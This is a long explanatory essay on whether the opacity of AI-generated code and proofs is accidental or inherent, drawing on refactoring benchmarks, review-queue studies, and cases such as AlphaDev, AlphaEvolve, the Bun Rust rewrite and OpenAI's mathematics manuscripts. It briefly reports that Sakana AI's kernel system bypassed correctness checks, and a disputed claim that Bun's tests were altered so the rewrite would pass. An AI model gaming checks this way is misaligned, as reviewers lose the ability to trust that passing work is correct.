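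Rewriting can also remove something the program needs. In one experiment that Kadam cites, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and after five rounds the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. In another, requiring each revision to pass a static analyzer raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyzer's rules didn't detect the deletion of defensive checks. A model may treat a check as clutter if it has no information about why the check is there. The same could happen to the odd-looking lines that Brooks attributed to conformity.

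Human reviewers catch some problems that the tools miss. In a user study of the repair system CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed its analyzer. A rewrite therefore adds review work, because someone has to confirm that the clearer program still does the same thing.

A rewrite can also break a program into pieces that a person can check separately. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, used records of people repairing code to teach a language model which ways of splitting a solution helped. In a 177-hour human study, the split solutions let non-experts solve 33.3% more problems and work 3.3 times as fast, matching experts who had no such help.

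By Brooks's arithmetic, a 3.3-fold speed-up means the new presentation removed about 70% of the time. That is a large accidental share for contest problems, which are much harder than school arithmetic. But the participants were repairing flawed solutions, and a person repairing code can run it to see whether it works, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether code that already passes its tests is correct. The experiment also used models and problems from 2024, so it doesn't show how well splitting would work on the hardest problems models can solve now.

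### Shortening correct proofs

Formal proofs avoid the main difficulty with refactoring, which is knowing whether a change has broken anything. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a checker confirms whether a proof establishes its theorem, so anyone can replace a long proof with a shorter one and know immediately that it is still correct. Lean proofs from AI models, like much generated code, tend to be long and convoluted because training rewards only correctness. For example, the system Seed-Prover solved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with a proof of 4,357 lines, 16 times as long in characters as the informal version.

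*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to shorten such proofs. Training started with 145,000 proofs by another model and no human examples of simplification. For each proof, the small model proposed four shorter versions, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at most 80% as long as the original, the pair became training data. The improved model then tried to shorten the new proofs, and the process repeated.

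To shorten a given proof, the system first deletes steps that have no effect. It then generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one and starts again from that. This is best-of-*n* with a reliable check, so the proof stays correct however many candidates the system tries. Gu and colleagues ran six rounds with 64 candidates per proof and two more with 1,024, which is over 2,400 attempts per proof and takes considerable computation.

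Their results on two standard collections were:

| Collection | Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (a university competition) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

Length here means the number of Lean tokens, the basic units of Lean code, excluding comments. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Across four of Seed-Prover's proofs from the 2025 IMO, the reduction was 49%, and three of the four lost more than half their length.

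All of this length was accidental, since the theorem stayed the same and the checker accepted the shorter proof. The shorter proofs may not be easier to understand, though, because a single powerful command can replace twenty explicit steps and hide the reasoning, much as the bit trick does. Gu and colleagues found that shortened proofs make better training data and that many check faster, but they didn't test whether people could follow them.

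A related experiment suggests that the clutter comes from training models to produce valid proofs without rewarding short ones. When a proposed simplification was invalid, Gu and colleagues gave the error messages to a theorem-proving model trained this way and asked it to repair the proof. The repairs often worked, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after automatic cleaning, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best simplification already found.

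### Does the removable share fall on harder problems?

The proofs seem at first to support the view that opacity is inherent in hard problems. The average reduction in length per proof falls from 88% on miniF2F to 57% on the Putnam problems and 49% on the IMO proofs. In both of the larger collections, the longest proofs also shrank by the smallest percentage. As a result, the total length of the Putnam proofs fell by only 45%.

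These percentages are minimums, however, and the simplifier does worse on long proofs. In one test, 63% of its proposals for miniF2F were valid, compared with 27% for the Putnam problems, whose proofs were also about four times as long as those in its training data. When Gu and colleagues trained it further on the evaluation problems themselves, the reduction from a single attempt on the Putnam problems rose from 15% to 24%. Generating more candidates in the last two rounds also brought significant further reductions on both collections. If a stronger simplifier narrowed the gap between the two collections, that would suggest the gap came from the tool. If better simplifiers kept stopping at about the same length on the harder problems, the view that this length is inherent would be more plausible, though still unproven.

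The studies of code don't clearly show that the accidental share of complexity falls as problems get harder. Paul and colleagues found that the excess of code smells over human solutions grew with complexity, but their tasks were far easier than an IMO problem, and they counted smells rather than measuring review time. Kadam's tasks range from short functions to changes in large repositories, but the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty because the code also differs in size, setting and purpose. The hardest problems may have no expert solution to set an upper limit on their essential complexity.

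However, a reviewer's time depends on how much remains, not only on the share removed. The average Putnam proof was about four times as long as the average miniF2F proof before shortening, and nearly eleven times as long afterwards. If a simplifier removed half of Seed-Prover's 4,357-line proof, a reviewer would still have to read more than 2,000 lines.

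## Agent-written code in growing projects and review queues

Most of the programs in these experiments stopped changing once they worked. But software in use keeps growing, and a coding agent that adds a feature often builds on code that an agent wrote earlier. Clutter that slows a reviewer by a few seconds in one function can then spread through a whole project.

### How small shortcuts add up

A tool that searches source code might start with Python files and two kinds of search, then gain five more languages and a third kind of search. If an agent writes separate code for each combination of language and search, the tool ends up with 18 branches. Writing one part for each language and one for each kind of search would take only nine parts. Each of the 18 branches may be easy to read, but a reviewer checking a fix to one kind of search has to look in six places and decide whether any differences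 between them are deliberate.

The branch counts are invented, but the tool is one of 36 problems in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a description of the new behaviour and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but it doesn't see the earlier conversation or any of the tests. Like the second team in Naur's compiler story, it has to work out from the text why the program looks as it does. The descriptions cover only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

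Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. One, structural erosion, is the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, roughly its number of decision points plus one. Its "mass" is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds 10.

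Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. The cluttered test for powers of two has a complexity of 6, so a program made entirely of functions like it would have no erosion.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Neither metric measures how long a person would need to review the program.

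None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

On one problem, the main function in Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model had replaced a standard way of reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. It never moved the repeated code into a helper function, which would have removed the repetition without changing the program's behavior. Across the benchmark, duplication nearly doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed. The decline came mostly from repetition across the program, which a reviewer reading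 one function at a time would not notice.

### Agents' programs beside human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. In this table, a step is one checkpoint for the agents and one sampled commit (a saved set of changes) for the human projects.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
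| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. But no people attempted the benchmark's problems, so some of the gap may come from differences in the kind of program. The difference in speed is even harder to interpret, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change only a few lines. The rise within the agents' own runs is better evidence, because erosion is a share of the total and doesn't have to increase as a program grows.

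More specific instructions improved the code but generally didn't stop it from getting worse as the project grew. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed specific kinds of verbosity and over-engineering to avoid, whereas the general requests for quality in Kadam's single tasks did little. With the specific prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out better, but across the prompting experiments its quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last with this prompt. So the decline isn't inevitable, but one model out of three is thin evidence that a prompt can stop it.

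The prompt may also have reduced accuracy. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 18 of the 196 checkpoints with the prompt and 29 without it. GPT 5.3 Codex passed 22 either way. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make a model fail several checkpoints in a row, and the gap of 11 may come from only a few mistakes.

Clutter may not hinder agents much when they later build on the code. In a matched comparison in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), five recent models continued from either agent-written or human-written code. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.0% of the time on agent-written code and 93.2% on human-written code. The gap was under three percentage points for all five models, and only GLM-5.2's exceeded the margin of error. An agent that can easily work with a 240-line function has little need to tidy it for the next agent, but a human reviewer might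 very much want it tidied.

The evidence on people is less precise. In a randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers without AI help extended code that an unknown predecessor had written with or without an AI assistant. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 for the rest, but times in both groups varied so much that the difference is little evidence that AI-assisted code is faster to extend. A separate statistical analysis suggested a modest disadvantage for people working on the AI-assisted code instead, also with wide uncertainty. The trial covered assistants from 2025 or earlier, not agents that had been extending their own work for months.

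### Projects that adopted an agent

Maintainers of real projects can reject bad code or clean it up later, so the benchmark might overstate the problem. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, which was usually between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that had the same main programming language and a similar recent history.

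Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If complexity rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 10% in the others over the same months, they would attribute the gap to Cursor. The comparison removes the effect of anything constant about a project and anything that affects all projects in the same month. He and colleagues also adjusted for lines of code, age, number of contributors, stars and new issues. They can't rule out that something else changed when a project adopted Cursor. A team might have tried it because they were about to build something complicated. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results measure the effect of adding Cursor to normal practice in that period.

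In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Complexity rose by an average of 41.6% and analyzer warnings by 30.3%, and these increases lasted. Complexity here means the total cognitive complexity of a project's code, so it can rise simply because the project gets bigger.

He and colleagues used a second model to separate growth from complexity. It estimates how each project's size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month. In this model, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings, which mainly followed the size of the codebase, but it still raised complexity by about 9% compared with projects that were otherwise developing in the same way. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 41.6%, because the second model controls for the previous month's complexity, and small monthly effects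 could build up. Some of the increase may also be essential complexity, since neither model shows whether the Cursor projects took on harder features.

### What happens to individual issues

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual issues instead of whole projects. They used names and email addresses in the projects' histories to find 302,600 commits that five AI assistants had written or helped write, then ran static analyzers on the code immediately before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the AI only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. This controls for issues already in the file, but not for what a person would have written in the AI's place.

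About 9% of the AI-authored commits introduced at least one issue, and those commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each. Nearly nine in ten issues were code smells. The AI-authored commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748) but added more correctness and security issues than they fixed.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could trace were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those under three months old. This suggests that an issue tends to disappear early or not at all, although the AI tools and the projects also changed over that period. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted the code around it, so not all of the other 77% were deliberately repaired.

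These results look better than the benchmark's partly because projects also use AI to clean up code. At Meta, an agent called RACER handles tasks such as removing dead code and reducing cyclomatic complexity. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), it was adding about 3,000 changes a week to the shared codebase, and 59% of its changes went in without human revisions. Such clean-ups remove accidental complexity, but each one adds a change to the review queue.

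*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that in popular projects, agents' changes had security smells no more often than people's and needed no more follow-up work per line. The comparison can't show whether this is because the agents wrote careful code or because the people in charge gave them easy, well-specified tasks. Claude Code's changes had more smells and waited longer for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the other groups' changes, which complicates the comparison.

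### Three reasons for a slow review

Agents can slow down review by producing more changes, larger changes, or code that takes longer to understand per line. The total review work is roughly the number of changes, times the lines per change, times the minutes per line. If Brooks is right about size and complexity, longer changes also take more minutes per line, so doubling the length of a change more than doubles the work.

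At Meta, both the number and the size of code changes have grown. Over a year, the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the average change that a person landed grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code. Together, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. These are year-on-year trends without a comparison group, so other developments at the company may have contributed. The developer-tools vendor DX reports that the median change at other companies has grown by 64%, a figure cited in its own newsletter (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*).

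Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University used a comparison group in their study of more than 700 companies that adopted AI tools at different times between 2021 and March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. Their method, difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide trends, but not for a reorganisation that coincided with adoption.

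UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) after adopting agents. The average time from submitting a request to merging it into the codebase rose by 49%. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that it rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. The share of requests for which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled, and comments per request rose by 35%.

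If lines rose by 30% and requests by 23%, the average request grew by only about 6%. Larger changes therefore seem to explain much less of the slowdown here than they might at Meta. (The average could hide a mixture of huge agent changes and smaller human ones.)

The number of requests could explain a great deal, because reviewers aren't reading the code for most of a seven-day wait. In a standard model of a queue, where work arrives and finishes at random, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests a team can review per week and λ is the number that arrive. If a team can review ten a week and receives six, the average is a quarter of a week, or 1.75 days. With 23% more requests, it rises to about 2.7 days, which is 53% longer, even though no request has become harder to review.

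The share of employees who reviewed code also rose by 14% at the companies. If that gave the team in the example 14% more capacity, the average time would fall back to about where it started. So under this model, volume could explain all of the slowdown or none of it, depending on how much reviewing the extra people did.

AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026, so the additional comments may not mean that the code was harder to review. If there were no AI comments before adoption, human comments per request rose by only about 4%. The near doubling in demands for changes is stronger evidence, but a reviewer who understands the code may still ask for changes because it is wrong or doesn't fit the system.

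In the companies' tracking systems, which list the features and fixes to be done, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in how quickly teams completed tasks or in the tasks' size or complexity. The companies were apparently writing 30% more code for about the same work. Unless the extra code went into tests, better handling of rare cases or untracked work, much of it was accidental complexity, and the time people spent reviewing it was unnecessary.

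*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in how much software reaches users. Large gains in coding shrank by the time of release, and four app marketplaces had somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. The paper attributes this to human bottlenecks and estimates that AI effort is a poor substitute for the remaining human effort, of which review is only one part.

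### Measuring minutes per line

None of these studies isolates the time it takes to understand a line of code. Meta and the Harvard study measured the number and size of changes. The Cursor study came closer by adjusting for size, but it measured a complexity score rather than reviewers' time.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes an experiment at Meta that isolated the effect of giving reviewers more to read. Reviewers who saw AI-written fixes next to the comments on a change spent 5.5% longer looking at the change than reviewers who did not. Engineers said they felt they had to read and vet every suggested fix before accepting the change. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the fixes for reviewers and left them visible to authors, without altering the code under review.

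Some of the remaining difficulty predates AI. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which the three main challenges in review were getting timely feedback, the size of the change and understanding the reason for it. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their changes. A change without a description leaves its whole justification unstated. An agent could write the description in seconds, but the reviewer would still have to check that it was true.

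To compare how hard human and agent code are to review per line, researchers could randomly assign reviewers a human or agent version of the same change, with both versions equal in length, and time their reviews. Including a shorter, cleaned-up version of the agent's change would show how much review time the extra length adds.

### Why ordinary work says little about the hardest problems

Most product work, such as a new payment form or search tool, is work the team could have done without AI, only more slowly, so a competent reviewer can understand its essential complexity. These data favour the view that opacity is removable, but only for this kind of work, where it should be removable under both views.

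Problems at the limit of human ability are also too rare to affect the averages much. If one change in 1,000 took a hundred times as long to review as the others, the average review would take only about 10% longer. Slightly longer changes across the company would raise the average just as much. A change that nobody can understand may never merge, and then it isn't counted in the average time to merge.

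SlopCodeBench is no closer to that limit, even though every model failed it. Its problems are hard for agents because new requirements keep coming while the old ones still apply. A good programmer could follow the ideas needed at each step. Evidence about solutions that even experts find hard to understand has to come from individual cases.

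## Correct programs and proofs that experts struggled to read

These cases range from four machine instructions to a million lines of code. For each one, it helps to know how people established that the result was correct, what made it hard to read, whether anyone explained it later, and what people would have lost by accepting only a readable version.

### Four instructions for the sign of a number

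A superoptimizer searches through possible instruction sequences for the shortest or fastest one that does a given task. Henry Massalin described the first in *Superoptimizer* (1987). One of its finds computes the sign of a whole number x, which is −1, 0 or 1, without any branches. The number starts in `d0`, and the answer ends up in `d1`:

```
d0 = d0 + d0
d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
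d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

Each instruction sets the carry, a single bit, to 1 if an addition pushes a bit off the top end or a subtraction has to borrow, and to 0 otherwise. The first line doubles x, which pushes its top bit into the carry. That bit is 1 only if x is negative, so the second line sets `d1` to −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise, and leaves the carry unchanged. The third line has to borrow unless x is zero, so the carry is now 0 if x is zero and 1 otherwise. The last line gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one.

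Like the bit trick for powers of two, this routine is hard to read because nothing explains why it works, and one paragraph would be enough to do so. A version with ordinary branches would use a few more instructions.

Massalin screened candidates mainly by running them on test values, which proves nothing about other inputs. Some later superoptimizers, such as STOKE (2013), use logic solvers to prove that the new code behaves like the old. In 2025, Wei and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite compiled code and checked its output with tests rather than proofs. Its programs passed the tests 96% of the time and ran on average 1.47 times as fast as the compiler's optimised output.

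### The instruction AlphaDev removed

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system from 2023, used reinforcement learning to find short sorting routines. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written benchmark. The saving comes from a step that puts A, B and C in order when an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. In simplified form, with A in `P`, B in `Q` and C in `R`:

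```
S = min(P, R)
R = max(P, R)
P = S            # AlphaDev removed this line
if S >= Q:
    P = Q
    Q = S
```

The first two lines put the smaller of A and C in `S` and the larger in `R`. If `S` is at least as large as B, the code then overwrites `P`, so copying `S` into `P` first has no effect. If `S` is smaller than B, it must be A, because C is at least as large as B. `P` already holds A, so the copy has no effect in this case either.

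Without the earlier step, the shorter version is wrong. Given 3, 2 and 1, it returns 3, 2 and 3, losing the 1. Removing the line also makes the choice between `>=` and `>` matter. Either works in the longer version, but with `>` the shorter one turns 3, 2 and 2 into 3, 2 and 3. A reviewer who sees only these lines can't tell that they depend on a step elsewhere.

If a routine only compares numbers and moves them around, its behaviour depends on the order of its inputs, not their size. Testing can therefore determine whether the routine is correct. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541, so anyone can test them all.

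DeepMind explained the trick when it published the routine. Routines based on AlphaDev's are now in a widely used C++ library, where a comment gives the assumption about B and C. Keeping the extra line would have added one instruction. Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers within months. In 2025, Ullrich and Hack found such routines by systematic enumeration instead of reinforcement learning.

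### A multiplication scheme and a scheduling rule

DeepMind's FunSearch, also from 2023, has a language model write programs, scores them automatically and gives the best ones back to the model to improve. One problem it worked on amounts to finding the largest collection of cards that contains no valid set in a version of the game Set with eight attributes per card instead of four. FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, beating the previous record of 496. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a set, so a simple program can confirm the result by checking all 130,816 pairs.

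When several programs have the same score, FunSearch is more likely to build on the shorter ones, because the researchers wanted programs that people could interpret. Because they could read the code for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry that they hadn't known to look for. They then restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and found better ones.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same approach to larger programs. Its best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the previous best general method, which Volker Strassen discovered in 1969, needs 49. The new method uses 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Expanding the products and comparing them with the right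 answer gives 4,096 equations, which a short program can check exactly.

A person can follow that check without learning why the unwanted terms cancel. Strassen's method would require about 2% more multiplications, or 23% more if the scheme were applied recursively ten times, to matrices with about a million rows. Strassen's method isn't self-explanatory either. Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published another scheme with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers, so at least the complex numbers were accidental complexity.

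AlphaEvolve also produced a rule that Google uses to decide which machine in a data centre should run a job. The machine with the highest score gets it:

```python
def score(required, free):
    cpu = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem = required.mem / free.mem
    return -(cpu + mem + mem / cpu + cpu / mem)
```

If a job would use half of a machine's free processing power and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory, the score is −5.25. So the rule avoids filling a machine's memory while leaving its processors idle. According to DeepMind's white paper, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

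Google had also tried a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and Google also chose it because it was easier to interpret, predict and debug. Readability mattered more here than for the matrix scheme because a good schedule has no exact specification, so engineers have to predict how the rule will handle workloads that nobody has simulated. They can do that because the rule has only four terms, although they can't tell from the code why these four, equally weighted, work so well.

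In late 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For some problems, it turned results for particular cases into a formula for every case, which people can study and try to prove.

### What a readable GPU kernel costs in speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics chip. In May 2025, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang at Stanford published several AI-generated kernels with timings for successive versions. One kernel performed a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and adds up the products. The first version closely followed the definition and took 7.02 milliseconds. The fastest version, thirteen rounds of revision later, took 0.795 milliseconds. It turned the convolution into a large matrix multiplication for specialised hardware, worked out memory positions in advance and loaded the next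 data while processing the current batch.

Insisting on the first version would therefore make the operation take nearly nine times as long. But programmers already had a more readable option, a single call to the PyTorch library, which took about 1.4 milliseconds. The fastest kernel was about 1.8 times as fast as that call. The call is easy to read because other people have written and tested the complicated code behind it.

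Even the factor of 1.8 overstates how much speed is lost by keeping the code readable. Some of the gain came from using less precise numbers, and the researchers accepted any kernel whose outputs were close enough to PyTorch's on random inputs. The model also described each optimisation in English before writing it, and those descriptions could stay in the code as comments. Reviewers would still have to follow the complicated movement of data, because removing it would make the kernel slower. That complexity is essential if the specification demands the speed.

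An expert may still be able to review a fast kernel. AlphaEvolve made a different kernel 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code, and DeepMind reports that experts confirmed the final version was correct for all inputs. Relying on tests instead is riskier. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from a system that wrote kernels, then acknowledged that the system had bypassed some of the correctness checks.

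### A million lines of ordinary code

Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is hard to review mainly because of its size. Over 11 days in May 2026, copies of Anthropic's model Claude, up to 64 at a time, translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The change added just over a million lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates it would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

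Bun's existing tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could also check the Rust version. They make more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the code only after every test passed on every platform. He says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a complaint that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass.

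At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each code change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code called another library to close a connection later, but released the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after it was released, then released it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy caught the error. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing it with the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

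He didn't read all of it. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours, or well over a year, to read a million lines. That is less than half of the three engineer-years he estimated for writing it by hand, so reviewing every line would have used up much of the labour saved, but not all.

Sumner asked for a literal translation so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust. In Naur's terms, the team could keep its theory of the program. But an experienced Rust programmer wouldn't write the code this way. At the time of his account, it contained about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, a keyword that marks code for which the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. He expects the number to fall as the team tidies up the code.

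The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked that it had landed in the expected place. In Zig, the whole line runs in every version of the program. The Rust line would have looked like a perfect match to someone comparing the two versions line by line, but it used `debug_assert!`, which is left out of the released version, along with the instruction to add the file. As a result, the feature that updates a web page as its code changes broke in some projects, although it worked in the developers' test builds.

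Claude also started writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem went away. That rule may be sensible for a translation, where most lines should be routine. But it makes a reviewer less complete as well as more sound. Applied to all code, it would reject the four-instruction sign routine, which is correct but needs a paragraph to justify it.

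Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the tests had missed many bugs in the Zig code, so they can't be good enough to approve a million lines of "unreviewed slop". Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the objection is a good one. Testing the rewrite was easier than testing the original, since the new version only had to behave like the old one, and Rust's compiler rules out some memory errors. Still, neither the tests nor the compiler caught the 19 regressions.

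Outside evidence about the result is fairly good. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, ran the same script repeatedly on both versions. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed under 120 MiB for 4,096. Willison (2026) found signs in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was already running on the Rust version in July. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August.

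The amount of code to review has kept growing since then. Shortly before the release, Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reported more than 5,000 open pull requests and quoted Sumner as saying that most now came from Claude prompting Claude. The team could understand the translation because people had understood the original, but new features that agents design will have no human-written original to compare them with.

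### Wolfram's axiom

In 2000, Stephen Wolfram found that all of Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false, follows from a single axiom:

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

Here p·q means "not both p and q". The axiom is easy to confirm, because p, q and r have only eight combinations of truth values. Deriving the familiar laws from it is hard, even for a law as simple as p·q = q·p. An automated theorem prover found a derivation with about a hundred intermediate results. Each step substitutes one formula into another, so a simple program can check the derivation.

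In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram described trying to understand the derivation a quarter of a century later. Most of the intermediate results are long formulas with no recognisable meaning, and he found no narrative account of the proof that a person could follow. Each step is easy, but nobody can say why the prover took those steps rather than others.

His failure doesn't show that every proof of the theorem is opaque, since the prover was looking for any valid derivation, not a clear one. Mathematicians don't need this proof to do Boolean algebra, because they have longer sets of axioms, such as Henry Sheffer's from 1913, whose consequences are much easier to derive. If they accepted only readable proofs, they would lose only the knowledge that this one short axiom is enough.

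### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems fully and special cases of another 27%. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

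Many of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the article and attributes it to Melissa Lee of Monash University. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers also found nonsensical explanations and formulas.

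Other experts easily saw the idea. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and he called these solutions deeply creative. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer already knew the main idea, but a reader who doesn't has to reconstruct it from the text.

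Some of the difficulty is evidently accidental. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited one of the most important papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans better explanations and citations in future releases. Neither fact shows how much difficulty would remain after good editing.

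Nobody yet knows how many of the proofs are correct. About 42% of the results came with a formal proof in Lean, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two were related to it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal at the frontier of mathematics.

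A formal check doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof that comes without an explanation, not the one that people can read. Similarly, an agent can write a plausible comment for code that works for another reason.

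A result can be useful before anyone understands why it is true. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, reports that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work by removing some technical complications. The proof hadn't yet passed verification, and Kim wasn't sure that anybody understood it. He was using the result much as a programmer calls a library function without reading its code, and he would lose that convenience if mathematicians accepted only readable proofs.

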